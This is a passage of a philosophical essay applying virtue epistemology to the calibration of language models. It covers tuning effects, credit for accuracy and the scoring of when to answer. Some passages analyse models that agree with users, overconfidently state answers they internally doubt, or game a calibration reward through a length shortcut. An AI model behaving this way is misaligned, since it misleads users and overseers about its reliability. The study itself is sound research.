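Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution to the generality problem. It must be a general rule, so that nobody can pick the type after seeing which verdict it gives. Its verdicts must be plausible. And it must not rely on the judgment that reliability was supposed to explain, as a rule would if its only types were "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". This last condition is a problem for anyone who wants to group a model's answers by how well its evidence supports them. Conee and Feldman also reject Alston's idea, which Tang borrowed, that each process belongs to a single natural kind. The process that produced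 Smith's belief was electrochemical, perceptual and visual, and science recognizes all three kinds.

Lyons gives a more detailed answer in *Algorithm and Parameters*. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if they share the same algorithm and the same parameters. For Lyons, an algorithm is a step-by-step way of getting from inputs to outputs. Looking up the answer in a table, adding repeatedly and using the method taught in school are three different algorithms for multiplication. Parameters are general conditions that affect how an algorithm runs, such as attention or drunkenness. Lyons notes that psychologists don't think people use one process to recognize ukuleles and another to recognize candles, so the types don't keep getting narrower until each contains a single belief.

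If a model recalls facts about history and chemistry by the same steps under the same conditions, Lyons's rule groups all 1,000 answers together, and the model is calibrated. If it recalls the history but works out the chemistry, the rule groups the two subjects separately. Lyons also counts the strength of a person's "feeling of knowing" as a parameter. The internal confidence signal that researchers found in Gemma might play that role in a model. If so, we should group answers by the strength of the signal, regardless of subject. This approach seems the most promising, because researchers can discover the right grouping by studying the model. But it doesn't settle the choice of environment, which Lyons treats as a separate problem. For a model, the environment includes the mix of questions people ask.

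Sosa faced a similar question in 2010. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, he asked which of the endlessly many combinations of seat, shape and situation count as competences, and answered that this depends partly on the conditions under which a society values good performance. A review of one of his later books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a driver who has drunk a gallon of wine and is driving underwater. Nobody cares how well people drive in those conditions, so it has no bearing on their competence. By this standard, the conditions that matter for a chatbot are the chat format and the questions its users ask, and good calibration in a format that only researchers use would count for less.

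### Changing the wording, the questions and the speaker

Sosa doesn't require safety for aptness, so a model's confidence could be apt even if a slightly different prompt would have made it inapt. But a disposition that works only in a narrow range of conditions is a lesser competence. In Marshall's interview *The Virtue Epistemologists* (2016), Sosa says that an archer who shot only at targets a foot away would be superbly reliable but unimpressive.

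*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the wording of a question affects two small models from 2023, the base and chat versions of Llama 2. It took 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions and sampled 12 answers to each. In one condition all 12 answers were to the same wording, and in another they were spread over six paraphrases. The paper then used the variation in meaning among the answers to predict which were right. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions.

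| Questions | Model | One wording | Six wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Base | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA | Chat | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | Base | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Natural Questions | Chat | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Cox and colleagues call these figures calibration, but AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks the answers. The base model ranked its answers almost equally well with or without the paraphrases, while the chat model ranked its answers best with them. The chat model's answers also depended more on the wording. With two wordings and six answers to each, about 17% of the variation would lie between the wordings even if wording had no effect. On TriviaQA, the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model, so the base model was also sensitive to wording, even though its ranking did not get worse as a result.

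A forecaster who hasn't changed can become miscalibrated when the questions change. Forecaster B rated each claim either 90% or 15% likely to be true, and gave the 90% rating to 90% of the true claims and 15% of the false ones. Suppose B sorts a new set of 200 claims equally well, but only 60 of them are true. B now gives the 90% rating to 54 true claims and 21 false ones, so only 72% of the claims rated 90% are true. Of the 125 claims rated 15%, about 5% are true. B's AUROC is still 0.875, but both ratings are now too high because a smaller share of the claims is true.

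Philosophers disagree about whether something that can disappear in this way is a disposition of its bearer. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, argues that an ability depends only on the agent's own condition, just as a glass wrapped in styrofoam is still fragile. Jennifer McKitrick disagrees, and one of her examples is a key's power to open a particular lock, which the key loses if someone replaces the lock. On Gómez Alonso's view, B's competence is the sorting, and calibration is what the sorting produces when the labels suit the mix of claims. On McKitrick's view, calibration could itself be a disposition, but B would have it only in relation to certain claims.

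On unfamiliar questions, a model's ability to rank the questions tends to hold up better than its calibration. Anthropic's trivia-trained model on arithmetic and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures both kept some of this ability, even though their probabilities were far off. On other tasks, the Anthropic model's ranking was weak too. Base models have a better record. Nearly all of those that Nakkiran and colleagues tested stayed calibrated across very different sets of questions when they answered directly, but even the hardest of those questions may have resembled something in the training text.

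Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They gave six tuned open models questions from MMLU, with each of the four options in turn as the proposed answer, placed either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's. They then asked how likely the answer was to be right and measured confidence in three ways: the probability of "true", a percentage, and one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". On these measures, the models were on average 16, 18 and 27 points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, and their calibration error was 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with confidence 8 to 22 points higher.

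Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between about 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Attributing the options to the user therefore reduced the overconfidence, but much of it remained.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model is more confident in an answer because it seems to have produced it. This makes some sense in ordinary use, where the option a model picks is right more often than the ones it rejects. But here the researchers had supplied the answers, three out of four were wrong, and the model could assess each one equally well whether it was presented as the model's or the user's. That label was almost no evidence of whether the answer was right, so by Konek's condition it should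 have had little influence on the model's confidence. Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answers.

### Lost, hidden or replaced

If a base model has a competence for calibration, preference tuning might remove it or replace it with a different disposition, such as a tendency to sound certain. Tuning might also leave the competence in place but hide it, as alcohol or tiredness hides a driver's skill.

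We should judge whether tuning has destroyed the competence or only hidden it, as tiredness does, by asking whether what the model used to sort and rate its answers still works. On the proposed mapping, tuning always alters the seat of the competence because it changes the weights, so the comparison with tiredness seems to fail. But developers can store the same tuning in the weights or in a removable adapter, and the model answers identically either way. It would be odd if the competence were lost in the first case and only hidden in the second.

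| If tuning has | Ranking of right over wrong answers | A simple rescaling | Internal probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden the competence | About as good as before | Restores calibration on many kinds of question | Find the old information |
| Removed it | Worse | Restores calibration only by moving every figure towards the average | Find little |
| Replaced it | Follows something other than correctness | Works on some questions and fails on others | May find the old information, but the model's answers ignore it |

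The chat format alone does not explain why tuned models are worse calibrated than base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration using the probabilities of the answer letters. The calibration error averaged 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models with the same plain prompt, and 0.22 for the tuned models in chat format, so most of the increase occurred without the chat format. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) likewise found, in three model families, that instruction tuning raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

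A large calibration error doesn't show whether a model still gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. In chat format, the tuned version of Gemma 3 27B had an error of 0.245 and got 25.5% of the questions wrong, as we would expect if it gave almost every answer a confidence close to 100%. Its confidence might still have been 99.99% when it was right and 99% when it was wrong. With two possible answers, a temperature of 3 would change these figures to about 96% and 82%, making the difference large enough to be useful. If its confidence were the same for right and wrong answers, no temperature could separate them.

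The results from Llama 2 suggest that tuning hid some of the model's ability to rank its answers. With one wording, the chat model's AUROC on TriviaQA was 8.3 points below the base model's, and with six wordings it was 4.5 points below. On Natural Questions the gap fell from 9.7 points to 4.8. About half the deficit went away without further training. The rest could be a real loss, or information that paraphrasing doesn't bring out. The comparison is imperfect because each model ranked its own answers, and one set may have been harder to rank. Reinforcement learning also had mixed effects on AUROC in the experiments by Xie and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues.

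Rescaling can lower a model's calibration error without showing that the model has kept its competence. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that a simple correction reduced a tuned model's calibration error from 0.182 to 0.021, and concludes that RLHF destroys calibration but preserves the ranking. But the ranking was poor, with an AUROC of 0.599, and the corrected Brier score of 0.247 was barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The corrected model therefore resembles forecaster A more than a skilled forecaster who has recovered, and tuning could have weakened a ranking that was once better. The temperature adjustment that largely repaired Anthropic's RLHF model gives more support to the view that tuning hides the competence.

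Researchers can use probes to look for information that a model's answers don't show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small Qwen3 model whose answers on one task were right only 50% of the time. Moving the cutoff between its two answers raised this to 81%, and giving it worked examples had almost the same effect. The model's scores still ranked the cases mostly correctly, but the cutoff was in the wrong place. Probes of the model's internal state did better still. A model can therefore have an ability that barely shows in what it writes, although this experiment didn't compare models before and after tuning.

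*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared the internal activity of base and tuned models. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in both, and it could be transferred from one to the other to change what the model does. This counts against the idea that tuning erases the basis for telling true from false. Du also examined entropy neurons, which make the output probabilities more or less spread out. They didn't account for the difference in confidence between base and tuned models, though they would be an obvious place to look if tuning hid calibration by turning up a built-in confidence control.

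Much of a model's ability to sort its answers therefore seems to survive tuning, though the usual measures partly hide it. Tuning seems more likely to replace the way the model labels those answers with numbers, because the tuned models' numbers depend on who seems to be speaking and, in Kumaran's experiments, on whether the model will keep its answer. This reading is tentative because the studies used different models and measures. A more direct test would train a probe to recognize a base model's correct answers, apply it to the tuned version, and see whether it still works on kinds of question that neither the probe's training nor the tuning had covered.

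## Whether the model earns the credit for its accuracy

Even if a model has a lasting ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, that ability might not explain a particular success. Griffey is a great outfielder, but when a ball bounced off his head and into his glove, he didn't catch it through skill. Greco therefore sets three conditions on knowledge. The belief must come from dispositions that the person shows when trying to believe the truth, those dispositions must make the person reliable, and the person must have a true belief because of that reliability. The third is the credit condition, and most of the difficulty is in saying what "because" requires.

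### How Greco assigns credit

Every event has many causes, and people usually name only one or two of them. Greco takes his account of how they choose from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's work on blame. People tend to pick whatever is abnormal. Sparks can explain a fire in most buildings, but not in a welding shop, where sparks are normal. The choice also depends on people's interests. When crime fell in New York, the police credited good policing, while the mayor's opponents credited the economy.

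Greco calls a cause salient if a correct explanation has to focus on it, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Suppose a visitor who has never heard of lotteries watches customer after customer buy a slip of paper, glance at it and throw it away. The visitor correctly predicts that the next customer will do the same. Chance is the salient cause of this success, even though the visitor doesn't know the slips are lottery tickets.

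According to Greco, a believer's ability is salient by default, because people depend on each other for information and need to know who is a good source. Something odd can become more salient, such as the coincidence that a watch stopped exactly twelve hours before someone read it. But luck in getting the evidence doesn't prevent knowledge. Someone who turns their head at a strange noise and sees a goat in plain view still knows it is there. So a language model could still earn credit for an answer based on a fact that got into its training text by a fluke, unless the answer were true only by a fluke given what the text contained.

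Credit may not require a high success rate. Turri points out in *A New Paradigm for Epistemology* that hockey players fail to score on about 90% of their attempts, yet many of their goals are achievements. In *Achieving Knowledge*, Greco's example of skill is the baseball player Derek Jeter, who failed to get a hit in more than two thirds of his attempts. So a language model that solves only one research problem in ten could deserve credit for the ones it solves.

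Turri also tested what ordinary people think. Participants read about Alvin, who learns from a printout that either 10% or 90% of his visual beliefs are true. They rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that he knew this. The average was 4.86 for 10% and 5.27 for 90%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment only shows how people use the word "know", but Greco defends his theory partly by appealing to that usage.

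### Norman and Mr Truetemp

A person can also have a reliable ability that doesn't seem to belong to them. In an example from Laurence BonJour, a man named Norman is clairvoyant, and his power is completely reliable under certain conditions. He has no evidence about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City.

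Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp has a tiny device in his head that senses the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. A surgeon put it there without telling him. He has no idea why he thinks about the temperature so often and never checks a thermometer, but he correctly believes that it is 104 degrees.

BonJour and Lehrer deny that these men have knowledge. Neither man is right by coincidence, and both would probably be right again, so the credit condition doesn't yet explain what they lack. Greco answers that a reliable ability earns credit only if it is part of the person's cognitive character. This means it must be stable and integrated with the person's other ways of forming beliefs, so that they affect one another.

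*Belief Ownership without Authorship* describes how Greco and Daniel Breyer apply this to Norman. They ask whether he owns the belief, which requires that it come from dispositions he shows when motivated to believe the truth. If he doesn't own it, it can't be justified. They also consider a version of Norman who, unlike BonJour's, has evidence against clairvoyance and usually respects such evidence. His belief has a more ordinary fault, which is that he holds it despite evidence that undermines it (a defeater).

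*System Reliabilism and Basic Beliefs* (Palermos 2021) connects integration with defeaters more closely. The paper is about basic beliefs, which don't rest on other beliefs. On Palermos's view, someone holds a basic belief responsibly if they have no defeater for it but could have had one. They could have had one only if the belief comes from an integrated system, in which other information can count against it. Palermos complains that Greco and others have left integration underdeveloped.

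This plausibly explains what is wrong with Mr Truetemp. If he would still think it is 104 degrees after seeing snow outside, the device is working in isolation from the rest of his mind. Suppose instead that seeing snow would make him doubt the thought, that he has learned his estimates run high near an oven, and that he uses his estimates to choose his clothes. It then seems reasonable to say that he knows the temperature even though a surgeon gave him the ability, so the ability's artificial origin is not the problem.

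The case is weak evidence by itself because people's judgments about it are unstable. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg found in 2008 that these judgments depended on which other examples people had just read. A better reason to require integration is that other information should be able to correct a belief.

### The case against giving the model credit

A sceptic might accept all of this and still argue that a calibrated base model deserves no credit, because low loss entails calibration and people trained it to have low loss.

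1. A model is calibrated if no easy correction to its confidence would lower its log loss.
2. Engineers chose log loss and ran the training that reduced it.
3. People wrote the text that determines which probabilities give a low loss.
4. So the mathematics, the engineers and the writers explain why the model is calibrated.
5. If they explain it, no ability of the model is an important part of the explanation.
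6. So the model deserves no credit for being calibrated.

The first premise has to mention corrections because low loss alone doesn't entail calibration. Forecaster C had a lower log loss than A, but only A was calibrated. With this qualification the premise is true, but it explains very little, because the theorem implies that a model is calibrated if and only if no such correction would help. Citing the lack of useful corrections is a bit like explaining a student's full marks by saying that the student made no mistakes, and it leaves open how the model became calibrated.

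The second and third premises are true as well. The weak step is the inference from where the calibration came from to the claim that no ability was involved. Evolution explains why people have good eyesight, but someone who spots a goat still deserves credit for seeing it. Griffey's father, also a major-league outfielder, may have given him both talent and coaching, but Griffey still deserves credit for his catch at the wall. The origin of an ability explains a success by explaining the ability that produced it, so the two explanations are compatible.

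Jennifer Lackey's imagined case of innate knowledge shows a limit to this reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that natural selection would be the most salient part of why such a belief was true. That seems right if selection supplied the belief itself. With eyesight, though, selection supplied a general capacity, which the person uses to find out something no ancestor could have known.

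Models show both patterns. A model that is 90% confident about every history question, because that figure suited its training text, is like someone with an innate belief. Anthropic's largest model in 2022 was more like someone using their eyes, because it became much more confident about the rodeo question once researchers gave it a relevant article. The training loss can't explain this response to new evidence, since the model's training was the same with and without the article.

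Salience also depends on what we want to explain. An engineer comparing two training methods can correctly say that one model is calibrated because of its loss function. A user who wants to know why the model was confident about one question and doubtful about another needs an explanation that refers to the model's abilities. Greco accepts that credit can vary with context, so he could agree with the sceptic in the engineer's context and disagree in the user's.

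The sceptic could still object that talk of abilities is empty. In a Molière play, a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to cause sleep. Similarly, if a model's "ability to be calibrated" means only that its answers tend to be calibrated, citing that ability doesn't explain why they are.

The finding on self-prediction helps because it identifies an ability that we can describe without mentioning calibration. Base models were well calibrated when they could easily learn to predict the spread of their own answers, but not when they reasoned first. A model has the same engineers, loss function and training text in both cases, so these can't explain the difference by themselves.

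It is still unknown whether models use predictions of their own answers to set their confidence. If this ability does explain their calibration, a model deserves credit for predicting what it will say. Crediting it for the truth of the answer needs a separate argument, because the ability concerns the model's own answers and not the facts.

### Integration in three models

Greco's integration condition gives different results depending on whether a model's calibration comes from pretraining, from further training with a calibration reward, or from an outside program that corrects its confidence.

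| Source of calibration | Connection with the rest of the model | Credit due to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Close, but it may not guide anything else the model does | Considerable, if its confidence responds to evidence |
| Calibration reward | Close if counterevidence changes the confidence, loose if a superficial cue sets it | Depends on which of these it is |
| Outside program | None, unless the corrected figure goes back to the model | For ranking its answers, but not for the level of confidence |

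In a pretrained model, the same weights produce both the answers and the probabilities, so no one could remove the calibration alone, whereas a surgeon could remove Truetemp's device and leave everything else as it was. But integration also requires the parts to affect one another. A model might give "Canberra" on 70% of its attempts without using that figure to decide whether to check a document or revise an answer. Most of the evidence that models use an internal confidence signal comes from tuned models.

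A calibration reward encourages a model to use whatever it can detect about its own solution, but it also rewards shortcuts. Suppose half of a model's solutions are long and right 40% of the time, while the other half are short and right 80% of the time. If the model states 60% every time, its average squared error is 0.24. If it states 40% for long solutions and 80% for short ones, the error falls to 0.20 and the model is perfectly calibrated, even though it hasn't examined any of the steps.

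To test whether a model's confidence is integrated, a researcher could point out an obvious mistake in a short solution. If its confidence stays at 80%, the model resembles the Truetemp who ignores the snow. If its confidence drops and it corrects the solution, the calibration is part of how it solves problems. A model that learned to use length as one clue among many could still pass this test.

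When an outside program adjusts a forecaster's forecasts, the two share credit for the result. Suppose a program relabels forecaster C's forecasts to match B's. One way to divide the credit is to measure how much of the gap between A's and B's scores C had already closed. C had closed about 90% of the gap by the Brier score, but only about 36% by log loss. So there is no single correct percentage, although C clearly did the sorting and the program fixed the labels.

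C never receives the corrected figure and would go on making forecasts in the same way if the program broke, so the figure is not integrated into C. But C and the program together might form an integrated system. In another paper, Palermos notes that Greco's condition leaves room for a person's mind to extend into outside devices, though Greco doesn't commit himself to that idea. Suppose the program sent each corrected figure back to C, C used it to decide whether to look something up, and the program learned from the results. The two would then affect each other in much the way Greco requires. Dividing every score by a fixed temperature wouldn't create this mutual influence.

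### Knowledge from other people's words

Language models learn nearly all their facts from text that people wrote, which raises a problem Lackey first posed for human beings. Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, imagines Morris, who has just arrived at a Chicago train station and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult he sees, who knows the city well and correctly tells him it is two blocks east. Lackey thinks Morris now knows where the tower is. But his own ability does little to explain why he is right, since that is due almost entirely to the passerby's knowledge of the city.

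Fiona sees a barn from the road and correctly believes that it is one. She doesn't know that local farmers have put up fake barn fronts everywhere else in the area. Many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn, because she could easily have looked at a fake. But her success owes far more to her eyesight than Morris's does to his choice of passerby.

Lackey poses a dilemma for the theory. If the standard for credit is strict enough to exclude people in Gettier-type cases like Fiona's, it also excludes Morris, and the theory implies that he doesn't know something he plainly does know. If the standard is loose enough to include Morris, it also includes people in Gettier-type cases, and the theory implies that their lucky beliefs are knowledge.

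Greco replies that Morris must be good at telling reliable speakers from unreliable ones, and that this earns him credit. Lackey answers that Morris can avoid toddlers and drunks but couldn't spot a liar who looked competent. If knowledge required that ability, a student in a first physics course wouldn't learn anything from the teacher, and a plane passenger wouldn't know the name of the woman in the next seat after she introduced herself. Wayne Riggs is willing to say that Morris doesn't know, because accepting whatever a random stranger says is bad practice.

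Sosa prefers to divide the credit. A quarterback deserves some of it for a touchdown pass even though the team made the touchdown possible, and a listener deserves some for a true belief that others helped to produce. Lackey objects that people in Gettier cases can deserve part of the credit too. In one of her examples, Isabella spends three days on a long proof. One night her roommate secretly deletes a negation sign, and the next night adds one elsewhere. The changes happen to cancel out, so Isabella still reaches a true conclusion. Her skill explains a good deal of her success, but she doesn't know that the conclusion is true.

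Suppose the manuscript of a reference work gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening, 1923, but a printing error changes it to the correct year, 1932. A model that learned the date from this book answers "1932". A lenient standard gives the model some credit for using a good source, even though the date is right only because two errors cancelled out. A strict standard denies it credit, but may also deny it credit for knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia, because other people established that.

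The dilemma therefore applies to models as much as it does to people. Anyone who says a model can't know things it learned from text has to explain why students can. One possible answer is that students choose their sources. Lackey allows some credit to a reader who investigates several historians before deciding which one to trust. A model's developers, by contrast, choose the texts it is pretrained on. When it answers a question, though, a model can do better than Morris, since the models Kim, Kim and Thorne tested were more confident when a passage came from a reputable source.

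Greco's more recent proposal fits models less well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now treats passing on knowledge as a joint achievement of speaker and hearer. The passerby meant to tell Morris where the tower was, but most people whose writing ended up in a training set weren't trying to tell the model anything. A user who gives the model a document and asks a question about it comes closer to what Greco describes.

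A passerby can tell Morris where the tower is, but no writer recorded the chance that a model trained years later would answer a given question correctly. So the writers can't take the credit for the model's calibration as they can for the fact about Canberra, though they still contribute to it to the extent that what they wrote is accurate.

A model can also learn from text which questions people find hard, and it could base much of its confidence on that. The people who wrote the text have the weakest claim to credit for information that is specific to one model, but the Anthropic team compared two models and found only a little such information.

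### Achievements without a human achiever

Some philosophers think machines can already earn credit for difficult achievements. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a leading Go player. *Artificial achievements* (Kieval, 2023) argues that the victory has the essential features of an achievement on the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account, and that it belongs directly to the system. AlphaGo's designers built it, but they couldn't fully explain the novel way in which it won.

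A move in the second game gives an idea of what Kieval means. The move baffled expert commentators, according to an article from the Prindle Institute. AlphaGo had calculated that a human player would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it, and played it anyway. David Silver, who led the project, said that AlphaGo "really discovered this for itself". AlphaGo would not have found the move by imitating the human games in its training data.

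Kieval's argument depends on Bradford's account of achievement, which requires difficulty and what she calls competent causation. *Succeeding Competently* (von Kriegstein 2019) explains that people cause something competently to the extent that they have justified true beliefs about how their actions bring it about. If AlphaGo needs such beliefs, Kieval's conclusion is open to the same dispute about belief as the claim that models have credences.

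Von Kriegstein thinks Bradford's requirement is mistaken even for people. In one example, Rudy drives well, although he thinks AA batteries power his car. Learning how the engine works wouldn't make him any better at driving across town. His friend Ben knows everything about cars and the route but has never been in a car, so he can't drive. Von Kriegstein proposes that a person reaches a goal competently only if their actions make success likely and they act that way because it makes success likely.

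AlphaGo satisfies this condition if "for that reason" can refer to a cause inside the program. It estimated its chance of winning from a position and used the estimates to choose moves. The network that made the estimates had learned from the outcomes of games, with squared error as the penalty. AlphaGo is also a good example of integrated confidence, because its estimates of success helped it succeed. A model that states a percentage after completing its answer doesn't use its confidence in this way.

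Bradford thinks that achievements are valuable because they exercise distinctively human capacities. Kieval argues that if machines can have achievements too, some achievements may have no value on this view. Sharadin (2023), in *Coopting Artificial Achievement*, accepts that machines achieve things, such as predicting the structure of proteins, and argues that this creates public value, which everyone can enjoy without leaving less for others. Good calibration could have value of this kind whether or not the model deserves credit for it.

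### Practice and feedback

Reinforcement learning may give a system a stronger claim to its abilities than other methods do. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish abilities from dispositions such as fragility. A vase is fragile because of what it is made of, whereas agents acquire abilities by trying to do something, getting feedback and adjusting. Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that programs built on rules of logic have only dispositions like the vase's, while reinforcement learning systems can have abilities. They think these abilities differ somewhat from ours, and describe them as a third kind that blends features of human habits and skills.

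On this view, a model trained with a calibration reward has a particularly good claim to credit for its calibration, because it stated its confidence, received a score and changed as a result. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model practice at answering but not at judging its answers, which may help explain why it can improve accuracy and still leave the model overconfident. Pretraining is harder to classify. The training program corrects the model's prediction at every position, which looks like feedback, but the model is predicting other people's words rather than trying out its own.

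The history of practice may not matter so much. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that an exact physical copy of a skilled person would have the same skills without having practised. They think this thought experiment misleads us about living creatures, whose abilities fade when they stop practising. But developers copy models all the time, and an unused model's weights don't change. If every copy is equally able, practice may be the usual way a model gets an ability rather than part of the ability itself.

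### Functions instead of motives

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, offer a standard for judging a machine without assuming anything about its psychology. An artefact has a design function, which comes from its designer's intentions. It can also have an etiological function, which comes from a history of success. Knives have the etiological function of cutting because earlier knives cut well, which benefited people and helps explain why knives still exist. On this account, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do what its functions require.

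When a program's designed function conflicts with its etiological function, the etiological one takes priority. Suppose someone designs a cancer-detection program that can't recognize the simplest tumours. Such programs continue to exist largely because they find tumours, so this one malfunctions even though it works exactly as its designer intended.

On this account, if developers and users keep certain models because their stated confidence turns out to be accurate, those models acquire the function of being calibrated. But if people keep them because they sound sure of themselves, they may acquire the function of sounding sure, and an overconfident model would then be working properly. Critics of the account have raised a similar problem about YouTube's recommendation system, which could fulfil its function of keeping people watching by promoting conspiracy theories. Replying in *Trustworthy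 AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept that the system would be trustworthy at keeping people watching.

Simion and Kelp are explaining trustworthiness, not credit, and a function alone doesn't settle who deserves credit. A heart still has the function of pumping blood while a machine pumps it instead. But to apply to a model, Greco's theory needs a way to say what would count as success without assuming that the model wants anything, and Simion and Kelp's account supplies one.

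Responsibilists would say that this leaves out the most important part, the motive. Zharov (2026), in *Turing Test as an Epistemological Trap*, relies mainly on Zagzebski, for whom an intellectual virtue requires the right motive as well as the right behaviour. In his view, a model that writes "I don't know" at the right moment only imitates honesty, because it doesn't care about the truth and can't take responsibility for what it writes. He adds that most language models can't express calibrated uncertainty and don't register that they know less about a rare medical procedure than about the capital of France.

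The evidence contradicts this last claim, at least as a general statement about models, since both Anthropic's 2022 models and Claude Opus 4.6 could partly distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. But Zharov's argument about motives doesn't depend on the claim, because even perfect calibration wouldn't show that a model cared about being right.

Whether a model without motives can earn credit for its accuracy depends on the kind of credit. In reply to Lackey, Riggs (2009), in *Two problems of easy credit*, distinguishes credit as praise from credit as attributability, which means that a success is properly the knower's own. Someone who opens their eyes and sees a goat deserves no praise for it, but the true belief is still attributable to them. A model without motives could earn this second kind, which is the only kind of credit Riggs thinks knowledge requires.

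Greco's theory is a little more demanding because it counts only dispositions that a person shows when trying to believe the truth. He says the person needs no beliefs about their own reliability, since finely tuned habits of forming beliefs in some ways and not others already amount to an implicit awareness of it. A model can plausibly have such habits, but it is less clear that it can try to believe the truth. If trying only means adjusting one's answers to the evidence, a model that lowers its confidence in response to counterevidence may qualify, but if it means wanting to be right, Zharov's objection applies to Greco's condition too.

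## Whether the model judges when to answer

Someone can deserve credit for a right answer and still have been unwise to give it, if they couldn't tell whether they would be right. In his later work, Sosa extends his theory to cover the decision whether to answer. His original archer only has to shoot well, but in later examples a hunter called Diana also has to choose which shots to take.

### Diana and the eye test

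An archer in a competition has almost no choice about which shots to take, but Diana, a hunter, can let an animal go and wait for a closer one. Sosa told Marshall that if the prey is far off, the light poor and the wind strong, a shot may show great skill and still be badly chosen. A shot that hits because of her skill is apt. It is fully apt only if she also competently judged that it was likely enough to succeed, and this judgment guided her. Diana's full aim is to shoot if and only if the shot would be apt, so she can fail by passing up an easy shot as well as by taking a hopeless one. The acceptable risk depends on the hunt, so she should be choosier with one arrow left and better targets nearby than with a full quiver.

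*Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* distinguishes similar levels of knowledge. Animal knowledge is apt belief. Reflective knowledge adds a second apt belief, that the first is apt. A person knows "full well" when the second belief guides the first rather than merely accompanying it.

*Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*, by Carter, quotes Sosa's example of someone who stops at the first level, from *Judgment and Agency* (2015). Sosa imagines reading an eye chart. Near the bottom he can no longer tell whether a letter is an E or an F, but he keeps going because the technician wants an answer. Without knowing it, he gets that line right every year. Sosa counts these answers as a low form of animal knowledge, because his eyesight explains why they are right. But they are guesses, not judgments, since he is trying to be right without trying to be reliably right. More confidence wouldn't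 fix this, because therapy could supply it. He needs good reason to think that he can read letters of that size.

| Level | Eye test | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal knowledge | Good eyesight produces the right letter, though the patient thinks it is a guess | A reliable ability produces the right answer, whatever the model's confidence |
| Reflective knowledge | The patient also has good reason to think they can read that line | The model also has a well-founded estimate that the answer is likely to be right |
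| Knowing full well | The patient answers because of that assessment | The estimate leads the model to answer, and a lower one would have led it to hedge or decline |

The last row requires more than calibration, because a model could have an accurate internal estimate that its answer is 30% likely to be correct and still state that answer as fact.

### A score that makes declining worthwhile

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a way to test whether a model chooses well. Each question comes with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, and with the scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

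p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Some exams have used penalties like this, including older versions of the American SAT.

An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. This version has a close connection with the Brier score. Suppose an examiner picks t at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t. Its average score on the question is

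½ [1 + y − (q − y)²]

where y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part y − (q − y)² is exactly the RLCR reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). So a model can earn the equivalent of a good Brier score just by answering and declining at the right times, without ever stating a number. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration.

Calibration without resolution doesn't help much here, because the model can't tell which questions to answer. Suppose two models both follow the rule perfectly on 100 questions, with a threshold of 75%. The first rates every answer at 60%, as forecaster A rated claims, so it declines every question and scores 0. The second rates its answers as forecaster B did. It gives only the 60 answers it rates at 90%, of which 54 are right and 6 are wrong, and scores 54 − 3 × 6 = 36.

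### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than declining. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it declines the other 40 and about 70 if it guesses, though guessing also produces about 30 mistakes. With a penalty of 3 points per mistake, guessing would bring its score down to about −20.

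Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining, while the tenth gave partial credit. Benchmark scores influence which models developers build and release, so a method that makes a model decline more often can appear to make the model worse.

Sosa makes a similar point about quiz shows. A contestant tries to answer correctly to win the prize but may regard the answer as a sheer guess, and the game sets no limit on acceptable risk. A model that developers tune for tests like this gets a lot of practice at answering but none at deciding whether to answer.

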